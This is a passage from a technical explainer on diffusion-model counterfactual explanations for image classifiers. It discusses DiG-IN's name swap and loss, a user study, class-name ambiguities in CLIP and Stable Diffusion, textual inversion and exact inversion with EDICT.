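DiG-IN now replaces only the class name in the caption, changing "dog" to "cat". Generating a picture from the new caption and the same latent would often change the beach as well as the animal. For example, in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a picture of a lemon cake, then changed "lemon" to "pumpkin" with the same random seed and got a cake with a completely different shape.

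Prompt-to-Prompt addresses this by reusing the cross-attention weights. For example, a position on the dog's flank might give 70% of its weight to "dog", 20% to "beach" and 10% to the other tokens. Prompt-to-Prompt saves these weights while generating the original picture and applies them to the new one, but takes the value vectors from the new caption. The position still gives 70% of its weight to the same place in the caption, which now contains "cat". The animal therefore stays where it was in the original picture but takes its appearance from the new word.

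Imposing the weights at every step can be too restrictive. In one example from Hertz and colleagues, a bicycle that should have become a car remained a bicycle. The composition forms in the early steps, so Hertz and colleagues impose the weights only in those steps and let the new caption control the rest. DiG-IN does the same, but also handles class names of different lengths, such as "Walker hound" and "redbone", by comparing their words in CLIP's embedding space and averaging the old weights accordingly.

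DiG-IN also uses the attention weights to locate the animal. It averages the weights for the original class name over the first half of denoising, which gives a map of only 16 by 16 cells. It then picks five random points from the strongest part of this map and passes them to HQ-SAM, a segmentation model, which outlines the object at full resolution. The resulting mask covers whatever Stable Diffusion associates with the word "dog". DiG-IN does not use the target classifier to choose the region, whereas *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the editable region from the classifier.

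### The loss

The optimisation starts from the name-swapped picture. It adjusts the starting latent $z_T$, the text embedding $C_t$ and the null embedding $\varnothing_t$, with separate embeddings for every denoising step. In the notation used for LDCE, the objective is

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\; \log p_f\bigl(y_{CF}\,|\,D(z_0)\bigr) - d(z_0, x_F),$$

$$d(z_0, x_F) = w_z \bigl\|(1-S_z)\odot(z_0 - E(x_F))\bigr\|^2 + w_x \bigl\|(1-S_x)\odot(D(z_0) - x_F)\bigr\|^2.$$

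The finished latent $z_0$ depends on all the adjustable inputs, $E$ and $D$ are Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, and $p_f$ is the target classifier's confidence. Because of the logarithm, doubling the confidence from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as doubling it from 0.45 to 0.90. The derivative of $\log p_f$ with respect to the target class's score before the softmax is $1 - p_f$, so at a confidence of 0.99 the gradient from the classifier is about a hundredth of its initial strength.

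The distance $d$ compares the new picture with the photograph twice, once in latents with weight $w_z = 25$ and once in pixels with weight $w_x = 250$. The masks $S_z$ and $S_x$ are close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by $1 - S$ removes the object from the comparison, so $d$ penalises changes to the beach but not to the animal. Augustin and colleagues mask the object because an ordinary distance depends heavily on the object's size. A limit that suits a small bird would prevent a car that fills the frame from changing colour.

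The printed formula leaves the strength of this penalty unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the background covers half of a 512-pixel image, changing every background value by 0.01 would give a penalty of about 9,800 when summed as written. Raising the confidence from 0.01 to 0.99 improves the objective by only 4.6. The code probably averages over the pixels, which would reduce the penalty to about 0.01. Someone reimplementing the method would need to check whether the code sums or averages before using the listed weights.

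The optimiser, Adam, updates the inputs 20 times, and each update requires a full run of 20 denoising steps. A counterfactual image takes 400 denoising steps, compared with 20 for an ordinary picture, plus the computation for the gradients and the inversion. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so the procedure recomputes many of them. To discourage adversarial changes, it also gives the classifier 16 random crops of each picture with a little added noise and averages the loss over them. In an example with a house finch and a vision transformer, averaging over such crops turned a noisy gradient into one concentrated on the bird. All the published counterfactual images of ImageNet objects, cars, birds, food and faces use the same settings, whereas LDCE needed tuning for each dataset.

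Most of the adjustable numbers are in the embeddings. Stable Diffusion represents a prompt by 77 vectors of 768 numbers, so 20 steps with two embeddings each make about 2.4 million numbers, against 16,384 in the starting latent. The embeddings' step size is also ten times as large, 0.01 against 0.001. Adam typically moves a number by at most about one step size per update, so an embedding value can shift by roughly 0.2 in 20 updates and a latent value by 0.02. The classifier therefore probably affects the image mostly through the embeddings. After optimisation, "cat" has become 20 slightly different embeddings, none of which has to correspond to a word, so nobody could read the explanation from the final prompt. The paper doesn't report how far the embeddings moved from the original word.

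### What the name swap achieves alone

The target classifier is not involved in the name swap, so its confidence in the result is often low, and the swap also changes too much. Augustin and colleagues illustrate these faults with two examples, and four of their failure cases also give the confidence before and after optimisation:

| Original class | Target class | Confidence after the name swap | Confidence after optimisation |
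|---|---|---|---|
| Walker hound | Redbone | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Head cabbage | Cauliflower | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Audi S6 | Volvo 240 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Polar bear | Brown bear | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Polar bear | American black bear | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Welsh springer spaniel | Clumber spaniel | 0.00 | 0.03 |

These examples were meant to show problems, so their low numbers are not typical. Mokady and colleagues provide a better estimate of how often a swap succeeds. They used null-text inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt to replace the main object in 1,000 ImageNet test images, and a classifier recognised the new object in 61.1% of the results, compared with 36.5% to 51.3% for three other editing methods. Their guidance scale and choice of targets differed from DiG-IN's, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that changing the prompt alone often produces the target label, leaving little for the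 optimisation to do.

The spaniel example shows that the optimisation depends on its starting point. ImageNet calls the target breed simply "Clumber", a word that Stable Diffusion doesn't associate with a dog, so the name swap turned the spaniel into a human. The 20 optimisation updates restored the background but did not produce the right dog, even though each used a gradient from a classifier that had learned the class. Augustin and colleagues attribute this failure to the distance between the embedding of "Clumber" and that of a suitable breed.

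High confidence doesn't guarantee a small edit either. The swap from Audi to Volvo changed the structure of the picture, and the optimisation raised the confidence to 0.99 without restoring that structure. The mask covered the car, so the loss had no term to restore its original shape. The American black bear also ended up too different from the polar bear in the photograph, although the optimisation did recover the original structure for the brown bear.

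Other limitations come from Stable Diffusion and the mask. Stable Diffusion draws hands and feet badly, and if it can't generate some group of images, DiG-IN may miss the classifier's mistakes on that group. If HQ-SAM outlines the wrong region, the loss protects the wrong part of the picture, though Augustin and colleagues found this uncommon.

### The user study

Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with DVCE by asking 30 unpaid volunteers to judge pairs of counterfactual images. They drew 30 combinations of photograph and target class at random from more than 3,000, all with similar ImageNet classes. Each volunteer saw the original photograph, four training images of the target class and the two edits in random order, without knowing which method had made each edit. Volunteers could stop early, so each pair received between 16 and 26 judgements, for a total of 590.

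| Question | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image realistic? | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Does it show meaningful features of the target class? | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Does it mainly change the class object? | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Which counterfactual is better? | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The remaining 22.5% of judgements rated the two edits as equally good. More volunteers preferred DiG-IN for 23 of the pairs and DVCE for six, with one tie. For one of those six, 73% preferred DVCE and nobody preferred DiG-IN.

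The study excluded every case in which either method reached a confidence below 0.8. This allows a fair comparison of successful edits but removes failures such as the Clumber spaniel, and the paper gives no overall flip rate. The study also had no third condition with the name swap alone, so it is unclear how much of the realism was present before the classifier was used.

None of the questions is about the classifier. Volunteers can tell whether a picture has the features of a redbone, but not whether the classifier used them. An excellent picture of a redbone generated entirely by the text model would score well on all four questions. DiG-IN's 17.6-point lead on target features is therefore evidence that people recognise the target class more easily in its images, but weaker evidence that the images explain the classifier better.

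For one pair, 90% of the 21 people who judged it found the DiG-IN image realistic, but only three (14%) saw meaningful features of the target class, even though the classifier had given that class a confidence of at least 0.8. The image may exploit a quirk of the classifier that people can't recognise, which would be informative even though it counts against DiG-IN in the study.

### Features from the word and features from the classifier

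Suppose the name swap gives the cat at the beach pointed ears, whiskers and a striped coat, and the target classifier responds to the ears and whiskers but not to the stripes. Changing the stripes then wouldn't affect the confidence term, or the distance term, because the stripes lie inside the mask. They will probably remain in the final image, although a plain grey cat would have received the same confidence. A viewer who compares the dog with the cat can't tell which of the three features changed the label.

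The optimisation can remove a feature from the first version if that feature lowers the classifier's confidence, and it can add one that the classifier needs. It does not remove features that have no effect on the confidence, so the final image can contain features that DiG-IN's prompt added but the classifier ignores. LDCE has a different problem, because its prompt can hide a feature that the classifier uses.

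The paper does not separate the two kinds of feature. A year later, Luu and colleagues still listed it as a key challenge to determine which features are crucial for distinguishing the target class from the original one. However, two experiments by Augustin and colleagues offer partial evidence.

In one experiment, DiG-IN edited the same photographs for four ImageNet classifiers. The name swap doesn't depend on the classifier, so differences between the results should mostly come from the optimisation. The table shows each classifier's confidence in "Model T" after DiG-IN edited a photograph of a jeep.

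| Image optimised for | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-V2-H | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-H | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| EVA02-L | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

ConvNeXt-L has a confidence of about 0.9 in all four images, including the three that DiG-IN optimised for other classifiers. It may be responding to features that the name swap had already supplied. ViT-B's confidence, by contrast, is below 0.1 in two of the images. Any feature that appears in the image optimised for ViT-B but not in the one optimised for ConvNeXt-L is therefore a good candidate for a feature that ViT-B relies on. The paper doesn't give the confidences for the name-swapped picture of the jeep, which would have made the comparison much easier to interpret.

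The other experiment uses photographs that EVA02-L had misclassified, with the correct label as the target class. The caption already contains the correct name, so no swap is needed, and the optimisation starts from the reconstructed photograph. In one example, EVA02-L had labelled a red fox as a kit fox. The edit raised the model's confidence in "red fox" from 0.16 to 0.76 and lowered its confidence in "kit fox" from 0.50 to 0.01. In all nine published examples, the model had more confidence in the correct class than in the wrong one after the edit.

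These edits are better evidence about the classifier, because no new class name introduced features at the start. They are also easier to make, since the photograph already shows the target object. Augustin and colleagues found that most of these errors came from ambiguous or wrong labels, for instance when a photograph contained several objects. It is unclear whether optimisation without a name swap could turn a dog into a cat. Augustin and colleagues included the swap because the loss has many local optima and a good starting point helps.

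The DiG-IN paper does not report two tests that could help separate the classifier's effect from that of the name swap. The first would run DiG-IN on the same photographs with and without the name swap. Features that appear in both results would probably come from the classifier. The second would replace the classifier with an untrained network. When Väth and colleagues did this with DVCE, almost 20% of the images still changed class according to other classifiers. The share could be much higher with DiG-IN, because the picture contains a cat before the classifier has any effect.

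DiG-IN's distance term penalises any change outside the object, so its images are better suited to finding features of the object than shortcuts in the background. For example, if a classifier recognises golf balls partly by mown grass, a counterfactual image should be able to show the grass, but the distance term discourages adding it.

Augustin and colleagues look for such shortcuts with a variant of the method that reverses the mask, so the background can change but the object must stay the same. The variant raises or lowers the activation of one neuron in the classifier instead of the confidence in a target class, and it starts from the reconstructed photograph without swapping the class name. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand. In one photograph, lowering the activation reduced the classifier's confidence in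 "fiddler crab" from 0.90 to 0.00, though the crab hardly changed.

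## Waffle irons and arch bridges: when a class name and a label differ

LDCE and DiG-IN both rely on the name of the target class referring to the same pictures as the classifier's label. But a classifier such as ResNet-50 learns "waffle iron" from what the ImageNet photographs with that label have in common, while a text encoder learns it from the pictures that people on the web describe with those words, which may show the appliance, a plate of waffles or both. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to look for pictures on which the classifier and the text encoder give different answers.

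### Searching for disagreement

They compared two classifiers that choose among ImageNet's thousand classes. One was a zero-shot CLIP model, which has only the class names to go by and learned from LAION-2B, a web collection of captioned pictures. The other was ConvNeXt-B, which learned the classes from ImageNet's labelled photographs. For a class $y$, DiG-IN adjusts the starting latent and the embeddings so that the generated image $x$ solves

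$$\max\; p_{\text{CLIP}}(y|x) - p_{\text{ConvNeXt}}(y|x).$$

There is no original photograph to stay close to, so the objective has no distance term. The search starts from a random latent and the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron", then makes 15 updates. An image of an ordinary waffle iron scores close to zero if both classifiers recognise it. The objective approaches its maximum of 1 only if CLIP's confidence in the class is close to 1 and ConvNeXt-B's is close to 0.

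| Class name | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | A waffle |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space |

The waffle and the stone bridge each match only part of their class name. The other two pictures show something for every word but combine these parts incorrectly. Augustin and colleagues think all four errors most likely come from how CLIP's text embedding represents multi-word names. Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer led to the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP and not from the comparison.

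Labels learned from photographs have peculiarities too. In a comparison of ConvNeXt-B with the vision transformer, the search found images of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt-B classified as "goblet" and the transformer as "red wine". Few people would caption an empty glass "red wine", but the transformer may have learned to associate the label with the glass, since ImageNet's photographs of red wine probably show it in glasses.

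### Checks on real photographs

A search that maximises a classifier's output can produce an adversarial image, so Augustin and colleagues also looked for real pictures with the same errors. They searched LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, for a waffle, an arch bridge, a spoon on a wooden table and a bar in space. For the bridge and the spoon, they found many pictures that confirmed the error. The waffle result was less clear-cut. ConvNeXt-B also had high confidence in "waffle iron" for some of the waffle pictures, probably because waffles often appear in ImageNet's photographs of the appliance. Only a few pictures matched the bar in space.

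The retrieval tool itself uses CLIP embeddings, so it favours pictures that a CLIP model already links strongly to the query. The retrieved pictures show that the errors occur outside generated images, but not how common they are. The only measured rate is for bridges. CLIP classified seven of the 50 viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set (14%) as "steel arch bridge".

The list of classes may be part of the problem. ImageNet has no general class for stone arch bridges and includes them under "viaduct", which usually suggests a long bridge on many arches. A person who had only the class names might also hesitate over a small stone bridge, because "steel arch bridge" gives the wrong material and "viaduct" suggests the wrong size.

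### From a CLIP classifier to a diffusion model

Having a CLIP text encoder doesn't necessarily make Stable Diffusion repeat these errors. The waffle error would carry over only if it came from the text embedding rather than CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use. Different CLIP models would also have to share the error, because the classifier in the experiment was a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14.

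The denoising network may also avoid the error because it uses the text differently. Zero-shot CLIP condenses a phrase into one vector, in which "waffle" may outweigh "iron". The denoising network receives a vector for every token, and may have learned from captioned pictures that the two words together describe an appliance. There is some evidence that this helps. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion matched pictures with captions better than the best CLIP-like models on Winoground, a test in which the captions contain the same words in a different order.

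Finally, the prompt would have to make the diffusion model draw waffles. A classifier can label a waffle "waffle iron" and still give the appliance a higher score, and a diffusion model with the same bias would mostly draw appliances. One could test this by generating a few hundred pictures from each of the four names and counting the errors. The disagreement search starts from such pictures, but Augustin and colleagues don't report an error count.

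### Parts of names, several senses and rare words

Stable Diffusion makes similar errors with other names. In *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023) generated pictures from ImageNet's class names. "Tiger cat" produced a tiger, and "mailbag" produced something related to mail but no bag. "Beach wagon", an old term for an estate car, produced cars on a beach. This last error resembles the wooden spoon, since the picture shows what each word means separately but the phrase means something else.

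Other class names have several unrelated senses. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a lifting machine, and a template that inserts the bare name produces the same prompt for both. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) generated pictures for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model from which LDCE's miniSD derives. At least five of the classes had wrong pictures, which gives a rough estimate of how often this problem occurs. Two names produced the wrong thing altogether: "wing", and "papillon", which is a dog breed in ImageNet but gave butterflies. "Green mamba" sometimes gave a car instead of a snake, "walking stick" sometimes gave a stick instead of an insect, and "iron" was also wrong in some pictures.

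The effect on an explanation depends on the method. If the target class is "papillon" and the photograph shows a poodle, DiG-IN's name swap may replace the dog with a butterfly, which the optimisation then has to turn back into a dog. LDCE is less likely to draw a butterfly because it only uses changes from the target classifier's gradient. But its filter would compare the gradient for a small dog with a prompt direction for an insect, and could remove much of what makes a papillon recognisable. The user would then see a failed or weak edit, with no sign that the name had caused it.

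Rare names are also a problem, as DiG-IN's failure with the "Clumber" spaniel shows. Schwartz and colleagues generated 100 pictures per class and tested them on classifiers trained on photographs of the same classes. The classifiers recognised 70.5% of the pictures of ImageNet classes, 39.7% of those of bird species in the CUB collection, and 14.1% of those of 50 varied species from iNaturalist, a database of wildlife photographs.

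These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the iNaturalist classifier has 10,000 species to choose from. It correctly classified only 28.5% of the pictures of 179 CUB bird species. Its accuracy on the varied species was still only half that. Some of these failures may have little to do with the name, since Stable Diffusion could generate a roughly correct sheepshead minnow and still get the pattern on its sides wrong.

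### Negated names

LDCE removes smiles with the prompt "a photo of a non-smiling person". Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so a text encoder has few examples to learn "non-" from. If the text embedding for "non-smiling" mostly represented smiling, the prompt direction around the mouth would point towards a smile. The target classifier's gradient would point the other way, so the filter would remove the gradient around the mouth, where the edit should happen.

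The results for portraits suggest that this doesn't happen often enough to stop the edit. LDCE-txt flipped 93% of the labels on the smile task across both directions. If half of the people were smiling at the start, at least 86% of the smiles must have flipped to "non-smiling", even if every edit in the other direction succeeded. But Schrodi and colleagues used their loosest filter setting for these portraits, so the classifier could have driven many of the flips even with an unhelpful prompt. Separate flip rates for adding and removing smiles, or a second run with the prompt "a photo of a person with a serious expression", would show whether the negation causes any harm.

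### Testing the diffusion model as a classifier

Using the diffusion model as a classifier tests whether it can recognise a class in a photograph, which is closer to what LDCE's filter requires than generating pictures from the class name. The method of Li and colleagues adds noise $\epsilon$ to a photograph and uses the denoising network to predict that noise once for each class name $c$, giving a prediction $\epsilon_c$. It repeats this for many noise samples and noise levels, then chooses the name with the lowest average error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_c\|^2$.

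This error is closely related to the prompt direction in LDCE. Writing $p_c = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ for the difference from the prediction with an empty prompt gives

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_c\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\varnothing\|^2 = \|p_c\|^2 - 2\,p_c\cdot(\epsilon - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

The vector $\epsilon - \epsilon_\varnothing$ is the part of the noise that the model fails to predict without a prompt. A class name lowers the error if $p_c$ points towards this missing part and isn't too long. High accuracy therefore means that the prompt direction for the correct name is usually a better correction than those for the other names. This is only indirect evidence about the filter, because the filter uses the angle in each patch separately and works on an image that the edit has already changed.

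How well a prompt separates classes also depends on the amount of noise. When Li and colleagues used a single noise level to classify pets, accuracy was highest at about step 500 of 1,000. LDCE begins its pet edits at the equivalent of step 382 and works downwards, so it never uses the noise level at which the prompt best separates the breeds. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) also reports better zero-shot accuracy from Stable Diffusion after restricting the noise levels for each class.

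*BiGain* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figure for pets, 81.0% accuracy for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with text prompts. OpenCLIP, the target classifier in LDCE's pet experiment, reaches 90.5% on the same collection. If LDCE's older diffusion model is no better than version 2.0, the filter relies on a model that recognises the breeds less reliably than the classifier it is helping to explain, so it could remove correct parts of the gradient.

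Li and colleagues report 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet with DiT, a diffusion model that takes class labels instead of text. This result shows how well a fixed label can work, but it is weak evidence about prompts. They found that Stable Diffusion, which takes text, still trails the best conventional classifiers. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) reports, however, that Stable Diffusion beats a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

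These tests are slow because the network has to make a separate set of predictions for every class name. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card to classify one photograph from Oxford Pets, which has 37 breeds. An ImageNet photograph took about 1,000 seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of making diffusion models faster and found that some barely affect the quality of generated pictures but greatly reduce classification accuracy. One common method, which merges similar tokens in the image, reduced computation by about 10% but lowered accuracy on pets by 8 percentage points. Speeding up LDCE this way could weaken its filter without noticeably changing the pictures.

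### Optimising a CLIP score

If the target classifier is a CLIP model, raising its confidence means optimising the similarity between an image and a text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP*, describe adversarial solutions as a known problem with this approach. They use "counterfactual" in a different sense, for pictures of things that a generator has never seen, and they don't try to explain a classifier. But the loss they criticise is a simple version of the same objective:

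$$L_{\text{global}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(E_I(x),\, E_T(\text{target text})\bigr),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. An optimiser can lower this loss by adding meaningless changes to the pixels, just as it can with an ordinary classifier. Even a visible change may be in the wrong place. In an example from Yu and colleagues, optimising for "green lipstick" can turn the hair green.

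An earlier remedy, the directional loss, compares changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. $\Delta T$ is the difference between the embeddings of the target text and a neutral text such as "face", and $\Delta I$ is the difference between the embeddings of the edited and original images. The loss is $1 - \cos(\Delta T, \Delta I)$. Yu and colleagues found that this reduces the adversarial problem but can lead to excessive edits, because it doesn't limit how far the image embedding moves. They add a second target, the direction from the original image to the target text, and penalise movement towards neutral descriptions. They also use CLIP to score the edited image from several randomly altered perspectives, because noise that raises the score from one perspective is less likely to raise it from all of them.

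For a CLIP classifier with two classes, the direction of the text is already part of the gradient. Let $a$ and $b$ be the text embeddings of the target and original classes and $v$ the embedding of the image. Ignoring the temperature,

$$\log p = -\log\bigl(1 + e^{-(a-b)\cdot v}\bigr), \qquad \nabla_v \log p = (1-p)\,(a-b).$$

The optimiser therefore pushes the image embedding along $a - b$, whether or not the pixels change in a meaningful way. Protection against meaningless changes has to come mostly from the diffusion model and from altered copies of the image, both of which DiG-IN uses. The finding about stone bridges also held in a stricter test, where CLIP made the same error on unoptimised photographs.

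### When the explainer and the classifier share an error

A zero-shot classifier has no label apart from the words, so its class name and label can't differ as they do for ResNet-50. The remaining difference is in how the classifier and the image generator interpret the same words. In LDCE's pet experiment, OpenCLIP and Stable Diffusion both use breed names. For portraits, Augustin and colleagues used identical prompts to define the classes of a CLIP model and to generate the edits.

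The two models may then share an error. For example, both might associate "Birman" with any long-haired cat with blue eyes and a dark face, whether or not it has the breed's white paws. LDCE could turn a Siamese into a long-haired cat with dark paws, and OpenCLIP would classify it as a Birman. This would be a correct explanation of OpenCLIP, since the classifier doesn't use the paws. A breeder would see the mistake at once, but a user who doesn't know the breed would have no reason to doubt the realistic picture or its new label.

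Shared errors also weaken the argument for the filter. Agreement between the target classifier and the implicit classifier is good evidence of a meaningful feature, but less so if both models learned from the same captions. This concern applies to DiG-IN's bridge experiment, because its CLIP classifier learned from LAION-2B and, as Sariyildiz and colleagues note, Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from the English part of the same collection.

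In that experiment, Augustin and colleagues edited images of stone bridges that CLIP had misclassified as steel until it labelled them correctly. In one example, the confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.00 to 0.99 as the shape of the arch changed. They conclude that CLIP seems to separate the two classes by this shape. They may be right, but Stable Diffusion's prompt also included the word "viaduct", so Stable Diffusion could have supplied the arches itself. Measuring CLIP's confidence on photographs of stone bridges with different arches would help settle the question.

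Schrodi and colleagues don't test whether OpenCLIP and Stable Diffusion 2.0 make the same errors on pets. OpenCLIP misclassifies 9.5% of the photographs and Stable Diffusion 2.0 about 19%. Both models would be wrong on about 1.8% of the photographs if their errors were independent, and on 9.5% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. An easy first test would be to count the photographs that both models get wrong and check whether they choose the same wrong breed. Another would be to repeat the edits with a classifier that learned the breeds without captions. Schrodi and colleagues had a suitable model, DINO with a linear classifier, but used it only for flowers.

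### Definitions, synonyms and learned tokens

One remedy is to add more words to the prompt. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which also lists a parent category and a short definition for each. Sariyildiz and colleagues added this information to the prompts, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated pictures alone and tested it on real photographs of the 100 classes. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy for two strengths of classifier-free guidance.

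| Prompt | Guidance scale 7.5 | Guidance scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 63.5% |
| Name and parent category | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Name and definition | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| Name, parent category and a background | 51.5% | 63.1% |

They inspected the pictures and found that either addition corrected many of the wrong senses, including the papillon. The gain in accuracy is less specific evidence of these corrections. Correcting two classes out of 100 would raise the average by only about two percentage points, so some of the 4.8-point gain from definitions at the higher guidance scale probably comes from more varied or more photographic pictures. Lowering the guidance scale had a much larger effect than any change in wording, and it reduced the advantage of definitions to 1.3 points.

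Parent categories can introduce new errors. WordNet's parent for "shih-tzu" is "toy dog", which produced many dog-shaped toys, and adding "shed" to "boathouse" produced sheds that weren't in the water. In a separate comparison, putting the template "a photo of" before the name lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 59.5%. LDCE's templates all start with "a photo of a", but this may not be a problem, because a prompt that produces less varied training pictures isn't necessarily worse for editing a single photograph.

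Definitions can also add unwanted features from the dictionary to a counterfactual image. WordNet's definition of the papillon, which Sariyildiz and colleagues quote, mentions erect ears and a coat with black spots. In DiG-IN, this text would clarify what the name means, but it could also add black spots that the target classifier ignores.

The evidence for synonyms is thinner. Sariyildiz and colleagues included all of WordNet's synonyms for a class in every prompt, so their experiment can't show what the synonyms contributed. A positive phrase may work better than a negated name. Augustin and colleagues changed "smiling" to "looking sad" in their portraits and got convincing edits. But sadness is more than the absence of a smile, so this also changes what the classifier has to recognize.

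Schwartz and colleagues learn a new word instead of looking for better existing ones. They insert an extra token before the class name, as in "a photo of a [new token] tiger cat", and generate a few pictures. A classifier trained on the class scores the pictures, and they use its gradient to adjust the new token's embedding while keeping everything else fixed. To save memory, they pass the gradient through only the last denoising step. After this training, the pictures for "iron", "tiger cat" and "Appenzeller" showed the intended class, but some of those for "beach wagon" still showed wagons on a beach.

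The learned tokens raised the share of correctly recognised pictures from 70.5% to 74.5% for ImageNet, from 39.7% to 57.9% for the CUB birds and from 14.1% to 25.8% for the varied species. The same classifier was used both to train the tokens and to test the results, so part of the gain could come from quirks of that classifier. When tokens trained with the CUB classifier were tested with the iNaturalist classifier, the gain was smaller, from 28.5% to 32.8%. A test on real photographs gives more convincing evidence. A new classifier trained only on generated birds recognised 48.6% of real birds when its training images were generated with the learned tokens, and 37.1% when they were generated without them.

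A learned token also avoids the problem of negation, because it can represent a class without naming it. Schwartz and colleagues used a face-attribute classifier to train a token for "not bald", and hair became more prominent in the pictures. The token for "bald" produced old men, which suggests that the classifier's training data linked baldness with age.

Other tokens picked up associations from ImageNet. The one for "American lobster" produced a lobster on a plate, and 55% of the training photographs that Schwartz and colleagues sampled showed the lobster as food with a plate. They warn that such a result may also reflect a local optimum of the search. The plate is a mistake if someone wants a picture of a live lobster, but it is useful evidence for someone who wants to know what the classifier learned from its photographs, which is why TIME learns its words from the target classifier's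 predictions.

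## TIME: learning a word for each class from the classifier's predictions

Jeanneret and colleagues posted TIME as a preprint in 2023 and presented it at the WACV conference in 2024. The method replaces the class name in the target prompt with learned text embeddings, so it avoids the ambiguity of names such as "papillon". To learn the embeddings, TIME runs the target classifier on its training photographs, groups the photographs by predicted label, and learns embeddings from each group. It uses only the classifier's predictions, not its gradient, first to sort the photographs and later to check whether an edit has changed the label.

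### Learning a word from photographs

The learning method is textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed for drawing particular objects, such as someone's own teapot. They add an invented word to the vocabulary and use three to five photographs of the object to find a vector $v$ for it:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\, \bigl\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \bigr\|^2.$$

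Here $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. The loss is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but the denoising network and the text encoder stay fixed and only $v$ changes. The text encoder processes $v$ like the vector of any other word, whereas DiG-IN adjusts the encoder's output.

The loss covers every number in the latent, so $v$ can lower it by representing anything the photographs have in common. Gal and colleagues contrast this with PALAVRA, an earlier method that learns words for telling objects apart. Describing a mug as black and white with text-like symbols may be enough for that purpose, but images generated from PALAVRA's words don't reproduce the object well. Textual inversion captures more detail, but its loss doesn't favour the details that distinguish one object from another, which is a problem when the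 aim is to find the few details a classifier uses.

TIME first learns a context token from all the training photographs, without labels, using the prompt "A [context] picture". This token should represent what the photographs share, such as a face in the centre of the frame. TIME then learns a token for each class with the prompt "A [context] image with a [class]", using only the photographs to which the classifier assigns that class. Because the context token is already in the prompt, the class token can mainly represent what distinguishes those photographs from the rest.

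Each token consists of three embeddings, which Jeanneret and colleagues train for 800 steps on batches of 64 photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this means adjusting 2,304 numbers per class. Training takes hours, whereas the diffusion models that DiME and ACE need take days to train.

### Reversing the denoising exactly

To edit a photograph, TIME has to find a noisy latent that reproduces it. Running DDIM backwards, called DDIM inversion, gives only an approximation. A denoising step has the form $x_{t-1} = a\,x_t + b\,\epsilon(x_t)$, and undoing it requires the noise prediction for $x_t$, but $x_t$ is the unknown. DDIM inversion therefore uses the prediction for $x_{t-1}$ instead.

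Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, avoid the approximation by keeping two copies of the latent, $x$ and $y$, and updating each with the noise predicted from the other:

$$x' = a\,x + b\,\epsilon(y), \qquad y' = a\,y + b\,\epsilon(x').$$

Given $x'$ and $y'$, one can calculate $\epsilon(x')$ and solve the second equation for $y$, then calculate $\epsilon(y)$ and solve the first for $x$. For example, let $\epsilon(u) = u^2$, $a = 1$ and $b = -0.1$, and start both copies at 1. The step gives $x' = 0.9$ and $y' = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.919$. Reversing it gives $y = 0.919 + 0.081 = 1$ and $x = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1$, exactly the starting values. From 0.9, DDIM inversion would return 0.981 instead of 1.

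The two copies can drift apart over many steps, so EDICT partly averages them after each step, giving each copy's own value a weight of 0.93. This averaging is also reversible. On COCO photographs, with captions and 50 steps, EDICT's mean squared reconstruction error was 0.015, the same as from only compressing and decompressing the image. DDIM's error was 0.420, but EDICT takes twice as much computation as DDIM.

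Denoising can be inaccurate even when it can be reversed exactly. *Rex* (2025) cites a proof that EDICT's error per step shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so using more steps doesn't necessarily reduce the total error. The paper calls EDICT generally unsuitable in practice for this reason.

### Steering from one class to the other

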